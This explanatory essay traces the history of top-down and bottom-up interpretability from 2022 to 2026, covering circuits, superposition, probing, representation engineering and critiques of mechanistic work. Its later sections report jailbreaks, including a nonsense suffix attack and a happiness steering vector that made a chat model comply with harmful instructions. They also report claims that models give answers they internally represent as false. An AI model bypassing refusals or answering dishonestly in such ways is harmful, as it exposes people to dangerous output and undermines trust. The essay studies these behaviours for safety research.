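# Top-down and bottom-up interpretability: how the distinction arose and shifted, 2022 to 2026

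## Interpretability before the two labels

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Engineers choose how a network is trained, but they don't specify what it learns. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and researchers have to work out how those weights give rise to the network's behaviour. In bottom-up interpretability, they start with single neurons and the weights between them and try to build an account of the whole network. In top-down interpretability, they start with something the network as a whole seems to represent, such as honesty, and look for evidence of it inside. The terms came into wider use in October 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) contrasted its top-down programme with existing work on neurons and circuits. Both approaches are older than that paper, and they share most of their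 vocabulary.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so a large model's space has thousands of dimensions. Moving along a direction in that space changes the numbers in fixed proportions, usually many of them at once. A neuron is a single entry in the list, so it corresponds to the simplest kind of direction, one that changes only that number.

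Most interpretability research assumes that some of these directions are meaningful. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture. Researchers usually model it as a direction, with the feature more strongly present the further the activation lies along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this as a sum in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, then the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The activation has to be a linear function of the features, but the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close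 to "queen". The architecture of networks is another reason to expect linear features, because most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues loosely defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They had considered two other definitions. Calling any function of the input a feature would admit odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties that people understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

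Linear probes and steering vectors both use directions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict whether some property is present. To change what a model does, researchers add a steering vector to its activations while it runs.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Their activations are (3,1) and (4,2) on two honest texts, and (1,1) and (0,2) on two dishonest texts. The honest mean is (3.5,1.5) and the dishonest mean is (0.5,1.5), so the difference between them is (3,0). The second neuron drops out because it takes the same values in both groups. A probe can classify a new text by comparing its first activation with 2, the midpoint between the two means. It would classify a text at (3,4) as honest because 3 is more than 2, and the 4 makes no difference. Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. For a dishonest text at (1,3),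 adding half of the difference vector, (1.5,0), moves the activation across the midpoint to (2.5,3), and every later layer computes from the altered value. Only an experiment can show whether the model then writes something more honest.

This example with four data points also shows a weakness of the method. If both honest texts happened to be more formal than the dishonest ones, (3,0) could equally be a direction for formality. Researchers guard against this with contrastive pairs, two inputs that differ mainly in the concept under study, but the inputs may still differ in other ways.

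### Reading circuits out of the weights

The older of the two relevant literatures on modern networks grew out of computer vision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to visualisations from 2014, in which Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges while deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. Six years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme that gave this work its name. It studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that it described as deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.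 The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. If a computer optimises an image to excite one of them, the image fills with curves. If a researcher slowly rotates a photograph that excites one neuron, that neuron stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts. The weights also support this interpretation. An earlier, cruder curve detector connects to a later one of the same orientation through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights trace out a curve. At each point along that curve, small pieces of curve that run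 the right way excite the later neuron, while pieces that run the opposite way suppress it. Finally, the researchers replaced the learned weights with ones they set by hand from their own explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Few explanations of neural networks before or since have met this demanding standard. A researcher who knows a circuit can make falsifiable predictions about what changing its weights will do, which is what Olah and colleagues meant by treating interpretability as a natural science. But these predictions are very local, covering only a handful of neurons. Olah and colleagues expressed the hope that statements about a whole model's behaviour could one day be broken down into statements about circuits. They described their evidence for the third claim, that the same features recur across networks, as anecdotal.

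The same essay reported an obstacle that would occupy the programme for years. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. These have no subtle property in common; the neuron responds to features as different as whiskers and shiny bonnets. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. A second finding suggested a cause. One layer of the network has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They guessed that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars from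 dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the guess in very small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained the networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. The outcome depended on sparsity, meaning how often a feature is absent. When all features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

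Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If each arrow has length one, a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the other two arrows. The network ends in a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so the −0.81 disappears. The 0.31 is interference, which the network has to tolerate or filter out. When features are rare, two of them are seldom present together, and the benefit of representing more features than there are dimensions outweighs the interference. The benefit is much greater in larger spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

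This account explains polysemantic neurons. The architecture fixes the axes but training determines where the features lie, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a single axis can cut across several meaningful directions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones. Superposition has since become the widely accepted explanation, though *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arise incidentally, from noise or from a penalty during training, even when there are enough dimensions. Whatever the cause, if neurons are not the units of meaning, a bottom-up researcher has to find those units before working out how they form circuits, a problem that sparse autoencoders later addressed.

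Meanwhile, researchers had extended the circuit method to language models, producing two widely cited results in 2022. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue repetitions. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability of "B". Wang and colleagues traced a longer circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary".

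*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post by the forum writer Charbel-Raphaël that was online by late August 2023, pointed out how little the indirect object circuit covers. The circuit concerns one token in one small model, and it explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it considers those two names in the first place. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the post noted, researchers had refined their hypothesis four times to recover 86 per cent of the loss, the error measure that training minimises. It also questioned whether circuits had revealed anything that ordinary testing would have missed. A researcher can give a model random strings to copy at intervals during training and discover that it learns to copy suddenly; the circuit work adds that the jump coincides with the appearance of induction heads. These objections cast doubt on whether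 descriptions of this size would add up to anything useful for safety, not on the descriptions themselves.

### Reading concepts out of the activations

A separate line of research tested whether a layer contained a given piece of information, without trying to explain the network's parts. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers in language processing trained probes for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, and compiled a long catalogue of what models represent. In vision, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. A researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that do not, then fits a linear classifier to the network's activations on them. The direction that separates the two groups is the concept's vector. The researcher can then measure how much a small step in that direction would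 change the network's score for "zebra" on a given picture.

A well-known limitation of probing is that a probe can find information that the network never uses. One way to test whether the network uses it is to remove the direction the probe found and measure the effect on performance. When Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, performance on some tasks fell.

In December 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced a probing method that caught the attention of safety researchers. It aims to find what a language model treats as true without telling the model or the probe which statements are true. The method takes pairs of a statement and its negation and trains a probe p to give them probabilities that sum to one, by penalising the square of p(statement) − (1 − p(negation)). A probe could satisfy this by answering one half to everything, so a second term penalises the square of the smaller probability,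 which pushes that probability towards zero. Zou and colleagues summarise the finding as evidence that models often know the true answer even when they produce a wrong one. Though natural, this reading goes further than the method supports, since truth is only one of the properties that flip when a statement is negated, and consistency alone cannot show which of them the probe has found.

Researchers next began to change activations as well as read them. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, searches for directions that influence whether a model's answers are truthful and shifts the activations along them during generation. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues published the same year, is close to the two-dimensional example above. It takes the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts and adds it to the activations as the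 model writes, without any training. Others soon used similar vectors to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

Charbel-Raphaël doubted that steering vectors "really count as interpretability", and asked whether they offered much beyond careful prompting. The doubt is weaker if the aim is to control a model's behaviour, but reasonable if the aim is to explain it, because a vector can change the behaviour without the user understanding why.

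### Where the two already met

Before the two labels came into use, interpretability researchers were partly split into two camps, though their techniques were harder to separate. Barez and colleagues describe communities in vision and in language processing that asked related questions, sometimes with the same techniques, but treated their work as separate lines of research.

The clearest case is a network that plays Othello, the board game in which players flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only on sequences of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained probes that could read the state of the board from its activations. This was concept-reading, because the researchers chose a human concept in advance (which disc lies on which square) and looked for it in the network. But a probe might compute the board from a record of the moves,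 even if the network doesn't. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network then chose moves that fit the edited position. The network therefore used the representation to choose its moves, which is a claim about mechanism.

In the discussion beneath Charbel-Raphaël's post, one commenter called this the most striking result in interpretability. The same exchange also covered the limits of the evidence. The edits show that the network uses a board state, but not how it computes one. It could in principle be relying on something like a huge lookup table instead of an algorithm that resembles the rules of the game, and settling that would take circuit work. The Othello study began with a concept, tested whether it had a causal role, and ended with a question about components, so there seems to be little gained by classifying it as either top-down or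 bottom-up.

Borrowing also went the other way. *Toy Models* belongs to the circuits tradition, but it describes how to find a concept direction by subtraction. Elhage and colleagues observed that in some parts of a network the individual axes have no special status. A researcher could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has different axes. This is true of word vectors and of the main channel through which the layers of a modern language model pass information. Studying single neurons makes no sense there, so researchers have to find interesting directions another way, for example by taking the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Steering research later used the same kind of subtraction to get its vectors.

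### "Top-down" and "bottom-up" before October 2023

Researchers who worked on circuits or concepts didn't need the two labels and mostly didn't use them. The earliest text in this field to clearly contrast "top-down" with "bottom-up" appears to be a forum post from June 2022, which predates *Representation Engineering*. Dan Hendrycks, one of the post's two authors, was later the senior author of that paper.

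Hendrycks was already sceptical about interpretability in 2021, when he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. The paper made no general call for interpretability research. He explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they preferred specific problems related to transparency, which they thought were more tractable and more neglected. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) covered the same ground for readers worried about catastrophe. It gave transparency its highest mark for importance and its lowest for tractability, because researchers in the area had not met the goals they set. Its "Criticisms" section listed reasons to doubt transparency research, though Woodside and Hendrycks warned that they did not necessarily agree with all of them.

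Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that one can look from the top down for general rules that capture a complex phenomenon, or try to build up from basic mechanisms. They thought the second approach had a poor record in other sciences. The mechanisms of evolution leave many adaptations unexplained, and knowledge of anatomy is of limited help in predicting whether a new drug will work. Most transparency research, they said, builds from the bottom up. Their criticism drew on a broader argument about complex systems. Anyone who studies a system's parts separately and adds up the results assumes that separating the parts does not distort the system, that each part behaves the same alone as it does with the others, and that there is no feedback between them. Woodside and Hendrycks doubted that any of these assumptions holds for a large neural network.

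The argument has some force against the hope in *Zoom In* that explanations of circuits would add up to an explanation of a model's behaviour, but not against the work on curve detectors, where the researchers removed a piece of the network, rebuilt it from their own explanation and found that it worked. The examples from biology support both sides, since medicine still relies on anatomy.

The term "top-down" was also vaguer in June 2022 than it later became. It referred to general rules and to understanding models "functionally", but not to a particular method. In the same post's section on honest AI, Woodside and Hendrycks mention forthcoming work that finds clusters of true and false statements inside models, but they do not connect it with transparency or call it top-down. The method was only later classified that way, for instance in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024),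 which places probes and the search by Burns and colleagues under a "top-down approach".

A comment beneath Charbel-Raphaël's post makes the distinction in nearly modern terms, though it may have been written after October 2023. It defines mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach that matches low-level components to parts of human-understandable algorithms and then works upward. The commenter thought this approach would be useful only if it achieved very ambitious success, which was still far off, and estimated that even the curve-detector work explained only about half of the loss. "High level top down interpretability" seemed to the commenter to offer a clearer route to usefulness. The commenter used the phrase for methods that never look inside the model as well as methods that do, a much broader sense than Zou and colleagues gave it. By December 2023 a nearly identical definition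 of mechanistic interpretability was circulating, attributed to the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes that definition and accepts that identifying the components is essential, but objects to the "working upward", the step that Woodside and Hendrycks had doubted eighteen months earlier.

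## The case for working from the top down

In October 2023 Zou and colleagues gave top-down work a name, representation engineering (RepE), along with a standard method and a long list of experiments. Their unit of analysis is the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons, which in practice means the activations of whole layers. They read a representation by finding a direction that tracks a concept, and control it by changing the activations, or the weights that produce them, so that the model behaves differently. They accept that circuit research has explained some simple mechanisms, but object that it takes a lot of manual work and has struggled with anything more complex. The long-term goal of circuit research is to understand networks well enough to make them safer, and Zou and colleagues think researchers can already achieve much of that without knowing the circuits.

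### Why start with representations

The contrast between the two approaches comes from neuroscience. Barack and Krakauer, in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), distinguish a Sherringtonian view from a Hopfieldian one. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from specific neurons performing operations on signals and passing them along specific connections. On the Hopfieldian view, it consists of movement within, or transformations between, representational spaces. Whole populations of neurons implement these spaces, and the identity of each neuron matters little. Barack and Krakauer argue that the Sherringtonian view is limited in what it can explain about cognition. Zou and colleagues match the Sherringtonian view with mechanistic interpretability and the Hopfieldian view with RepE. But neuroscientists had not settled the matter. Barack and Krakauer both took part in a 2023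 session at the conference CCN titled *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The analogy also leaves out that researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial network exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so an approach may be workable in a model even if it is hopeless in a brain.

Zou and colleagues take a more general argument from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. Complex systems have emergent properties, which none of their parts has alone, and these need rules of their own. Zou and colleagues also cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who advised choosing units of analysis at the level where general rules can be found. This is a good reason not to expect too much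 from assembling parts, but it doesn't settle which high-level units are the right ones. Honesty, for example, might turn out to be several different things inside a model.

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues list what they associate with each approach:

| Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|
| Composition | Decomposition |
| Small chunks | Big chunks |
| Neurons, circuits and mechanisms | Representations |
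| Brain and neurobiology | Mind and psychology |
| Mechanistic explanations | Functional explanations |
| Find small mechanisms and combine them, then repeat | Break a large problem into subsystems, then repeat |
| Microscopic | Macroscopic |

The table combines several distinctions, including the size of the unit, the order of work and the kind of explanation. A study can be top-down in one respect and bottom-up in another, as when a researcher starts from a concept and then looks for the neurons behind it.

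In the appendix, Zou and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting a purely bottom-up approach. Reducing a system to many small mechanisms tends to miss its emergent properties. It also makes the system hard to control, because changing one mechanism can have diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere. Safety engineers commonly work from the top down instead. Zou and colleagues add that one could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its assembly code (the basic instructions a processor carries out), but that this is not necessarily useful. They liken RepE to biology and mechanistic interpretability to chemistry, because the two sciences overlap but biology is still a subject of its own.

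Even so, Zou and colleagues end the appendix by adopting Gell-Mann's image of staircases between the bottom level and the top, and conclude that there should be research on both mechanistic interpretability and reading representations. In 2023, then, they objected to working only from the bottom up.

### How the reading method works

Zou and colleagues' basic technique is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). In a plain-language summary, they compare it to an MRI scan, in which doctors watch which parts of the brain become active during a task. A researcher using LAT puts the model in a situation that should bring out a concept, records the model's activations and looks for a pattern in them.

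For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher begins by placing each stimulus in a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer. The template breaks off just where the model would have to state the amount. In a test where the task was to pick the happier of two scenarios, accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues left the template out. For processes such as lying, which they call functions, they give the model the same text under two instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest person and to pretend to be a dishonest one.

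The researcher then collects activations. For a concept, these usually come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For a function, they come from every token of the response, because the model continues to be honest or dishonest as it writes.

To find the direction, the researcher groups the activations into pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and normalises the differences so that large ones do not dominate. The researcher then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This first principal component is the reading vector. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by the reading vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

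In the two-neuron example from the previous section, pairing the honest text at (3,1) with the dishonest one at (1,1) gives a difference of (2,0), and pairing (4,2) with (0,2) gives (4,0). Scaled to length one, both become (1,0). PCA subtracts the average before it measures variation, so two identical differences would leave no variation to measure. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem for functions by reversing every other difference. Here, that gives (1,0) and (−1,0), which average to zero and vary only along the first axis, so the reading vector is (1,0). On this vector, the honest texts score 3 and 4, and the dishonest ones score 1 and 0.

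Zou and colleagues typically need only 5 to 128 pairs, and even random pairs often work. They call the procedure unsupervised because the direction comes from texts without labels, but the researcher still needs labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true". A principal component has no sign, since (−1,0) describes the same line as (1,0). Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs with random pairs did much worse than average because the few texts in the sample happened to differ in some superficial way, and PCA found that difference instead.

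The method also depends on the concept lying roughly along a line. In their survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the claim that some features are linear than for the claim that all are. Where a concept is not linear, pushing a model along a single direction may change other things too. Critics have also objected that LAT is just a linear probe.

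### From reading to control

As with any other probe, a reading vector's high accuracy establishes only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues propose further tests. A researcher can remove the direction, as Elazar and colleagues did, and can then put it back to see whether performance recovers. A researcher can also strengthen or suppress the direction and watch the model's behaviour.

Zou and colleagues tested part of this scheme on the concept of utility, which here means roughly how pleasant a situation is, and compared several ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression, a standard supervised probe, gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed the model's behaviour, so the probe had found a direction that the model hardly used. The difference between the averages of the two groups, which also uses labels, performed best overall.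 PCA, the unsupervised method they adopted as their default, also did well, but the comparison counts slightly against that choice.

Once a researcher has a vector v, they can apply it to an activation R in several ways. The simplest is to add or subtract it, giving R + v or R − v. A conditional version, R + sign(R·v)v, pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans. This is useful for a concept like harmfulness, because adding v every time would make every request look harmful. Projection, R − (R·v/‖v‖²)v, removes the concept. If R is (3,1) and v is (1,0), the result is (0,1).

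A reading vector is limited because it is the same for every input, so Zou and colleagues also compute contrast vectors. They run each input through the model under two opposite instructions, such as to answer truthfully and to answer untruthfully, and use the difference between the resulting activations. This takes more than three times as much computation whenever the model runs. To avoid the extra computation, they introduced LoRRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training penalises the distance between the altered model's activations and the original activations plus a multiple of the contrast vector. The trained model then produces the shifted activations without having to compute contrast vectors each time it runs.

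### The results and their baselines

The best-known results concern TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the standard method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues added a heuristic baseline, which prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from very low to very high and weights the steps by their probabilities. They ran LAT with three sets of stimuli and used validation examples to choose the layer. The table gives percentage accuracy for the three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models.

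| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Heuristic | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, first set of stimuli | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, second set | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, third set | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, with models giving answers that they internally represent as false. The baselines support a weaker conclusion. For the 70B model, LAT improved on the standard score by up to 39.9 points, but the heuristic, which asks a different question and has no access to the activations, accounted for 29.3 of those points. For the 13B model, LAT was at best four points ahead of the heuristic, and it was slightly behind with one set of stimuli. The smallest model was the only one in which reading the activations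 recovered much that asking did not. The low standard scores can also be explained without dishonesty. People often repeat misconceptions, so a misconception may be the most probable text.

On five other question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before each question. LAT scored higher on all five, by 0.8 to 10.8 points, averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2. In a separate comparison across six tasks, LAT averaged 82 per cent and the consistency method of Burns and colleagues averaged 69, though the gap ranged from 2 to 29 points depending on the task. This comparison used a single model, DeBERTa, which reads text but does not generate it. Zou and colleagues took the older method's scores from Burns and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the method. LAT had its own templates for each task, so some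 of the difference may come from better prompts rather than a better way of finding the direction.

In the control experiments, Zou and colleagues tried to raise the 13B model's standard TruthfulQA score, which started at 35.9 per cent. A variant of activation addition brought it to 38.8, a reading vector to 42.4, LoRRA to 47.5 and contrast vectors to 54.0. The contrast vectors produced the 18.1-point improvement reported at the start of the paper. Telling the model to be more truthful did not work, so the vectors do more than repeat an instruction. The reading vector best fits the idea that a model has one direction for honesty, which researchers can find once and then strengthen, but it produced only 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The rest of the gain depended on computing a new direction for each input.

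Some of the most useful evidence comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues attacked Vicuna-13B by adding a string of near-nonsense to harmful requests, which worked in the vast majority of cases. A reading vector still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, so the attack seems to work by some means other than making the request look harmless. When they amplified the direction with the conditional method, the model refused 83 per cent of harmful requests under this attack, up from 16. It also followed slightly fewer harmless instructions, 92 per cent instead of 98.

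In another experiment, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B refused all 500 harmful instructions it received, but complied with all of them when Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness. The appendix criticises bottom-up control for its diffuse and unexpected effects, yet this concept-level change had the same kind of effect. Their indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They suggest that it may be responding to the phrase's strong association with immoral acts and may not reliably track intent.

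### What happens when researchers remove a layer

The boldest claim in the 2023 paper is that circuits probably cannot fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Zou and colleagues base it on studies in which networks kept working after researchers deleted entire layers, a result they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

The oldest of these studies is *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). In a traditional image classifier, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so an input x becomes x + f(x). If a researcher deletes the block, x still gets through. Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from VGG, a traditional network, and its accuracy fell to chance every time. When they did the same to a residual network with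 110 layers, most deletions made no noticeable difference.

This is because information can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks. After ten were deleted, 2⁴⁴ paths remained and the error rate was around 0.2. Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on an answer.

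Language models have the same kind of skip connections and behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, reports that only the first layer is crucial and that deleting any other has an almost imperceptible effect on prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found a somewhat larger effect in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). When they deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy, though interfering with the first layer was again catastrophic.

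McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how the rest of a network responds when part of it is disabled. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model the beginnings of factual statements and disabled its attention layers one at a time. Often a later attention layer contributed more than usual and made up for part of the loss. Late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. These effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score in the middle of the network, where they were strongest.

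These studies show that not every component of the network is indispensable. They also show that a common method, removing a component to see what changes, can mislead. If little changes, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the component was doing nothing, when another component has compensated for its loss.

Self-repair does not rule out circuits, because a circuit can contain backup components. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. One component normally passes on a value u. A second outputs zero while the first is working and outputs u if the first fails. Removing the first component therefore leaves the result unchanged, and the two components and their connection explain exactly why. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads of this sort in the indirect object circuit described in the previous section. McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair may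 be a mechanism that recurs across networks, of the kind Olah and colleagues hoped to find. But they warn that self-repair makes it harder to tell which component is responsible for an output.

The argument also has a gap because it relies on average scores. If a model keeps 95 per cent of its accuracy without a layer, that layer may still have held a circuit that matters for the remaining 5 per cent. Lad and colleagues see no conflict between robustness and specialisation. They propose that a model works in four overlapping stages, from joining word fragments into meaningful units to sharpening the final prediction, and cite earlier findings about specialised neurons and attention heads as support.

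The claim by Zou and colleagues holds up only as a practical worry that an account including all the backups might be too long for anyone to use. Deleting layers cannot show how long that account would have to be. The stronger version of the claim, about what is possible in principle, is also hard to reconcile with their own appendix, which accepts that a network's representations can in principle be derived from interactions among neurons.

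### The position hardens

A year later, the emphasis had moved towards practical results. In *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk published in October 2024, Zou (2024) began with a saying from research on attacks against AI systems, that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much. He thought the same was true of interpretability. In his view, work on small models in constrained settings was interesting but had little impact on how people monitored and controlled the systems in use.

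Zou also gave a new example of emergence, the ideal gas law. A gas consists of a vast number of particles moving chaotically, but the law relates its pressure, volume and temperature in one short equation that people can use without tracking the particles. He hoped to find similar rules for neural networks. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, which also lets them predict when it will fail, for instance in a very dense gas. But Zou had no such derivation for a RepE direction like honesty, so the only way to find its limits was to test it.

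His main example of practical use was circuit breaking, which is unrelated to circuits in the mechanistic sense. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse at the outset, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can often obtain the entire harmful answer. In circuit breaking, researchers identify the representations that lead to harmful output and train the model to break off when it reaches them, rather than training it against particular attacks.

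Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, tested this in a public competition. Participants broke all of the other companies' models within about an hour, he said, but some of Gray Swan's models, called Cygnet, were still unbroken after a month. An open contest is a harder test than a developer's private benchmark, but Gray Swan was both organiser and contestant, and Cygnet used other techniques besides circuit breaking. Zou acknowledged that people with access to a model's weights could probably still defeat its defences, for example by fine-tuning it, and that one Cygnet model had been partly broken. He also said that combining the top-down and bottom-up approaches could be interesting.

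Hendrycks, the senior author of the 2023 paper, went further in May 2025. His AI Frontiers essay with Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argues that the field should devote fewer resources to mechanistic work. Part of the argument is familiar from 2022 and 2023. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often cannot explain their own choices. A driver may have no clear reason for taking one parking space over the next, because many small influences produced the decision. If a model's decisions are like this, there may be no series of steps for researchers to uncover. They point out, fairly, that the existence of such steps is an assumption.

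The argument from compression is new. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if so short a text could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

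This argument is persuasive against anyone who hopes to describe a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against an explanation of a single decision, or against a long account that researchers store and search as engineers do with a large program's code. It also applies at least as strongly to RepE, because a reading vector reduces a concept to a few thousand numbers, far fewer than a model's weights. Such a summary can get unusual cases wrong, as the immorality indicator did when it responded to "use the gun".

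They base their recommendation mainly on the field's track record, which they describe as more than a decade of investment with almost no return. Feature visualisation, which creates images that excite a given neuron, often produced strange pictures, and many neurons turned out to be polysemantic. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. One study of the language model BERT found a clear pattern in what excited a neuron, but the pattern did not hold on a different set of texts. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but their account of it worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the company's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

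Several of these failures are real, but not all of them belong to mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had listed saliency maps and feature visualisation as separate approaches, and saliency maps do not describe circuits. The Chinchilla study is the most relevant, because it tested whether circuit analysis works on a large model and found that it worked only partly at best. The comparison is also uneven, because Hendrycks and Hiscott favour RepE and list its successes, such as making models more honest and more resistant to attack, but do not examine its failures in the same way.

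They advise funding mechanistic research according to its results, rather than ending it, and making strategic plans on the assumption that it will not work out. The 2023 appendix had already called mechanisms a flawed basis for understanding complex systems, so their recommendations changed more than their view of mechanisms. Both texts cite Gell-Mann. The appendix uses his image of staircases to argue for work at both levels, while the essay quotes his advice to look for general rules at the level of the phenomena.

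## The mechanistic programme's own case and its replies

Representation engineering requires a researcher to choose a concept first. This is easy for honesty, which has a name and for which anyone can write contrasting instructions. It is much harder for a danger nobody has anticipated, because nobody will think to write the contrastive pairs. A bottom-up method divides a model's activity into parts without a list of what to expect, so it could find something no one would have tested for. This is probably the best argument for the mechanistic programme, since it holds however well top-down methods perform on the concepts researchers give them.

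The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *The Story So Far* (2026) that a probe for cats can help to check whether the concept is active in a model, but that researchers learn very little from it about how the model would answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine. The reliability of the check also depends on the accuracy of the probe.

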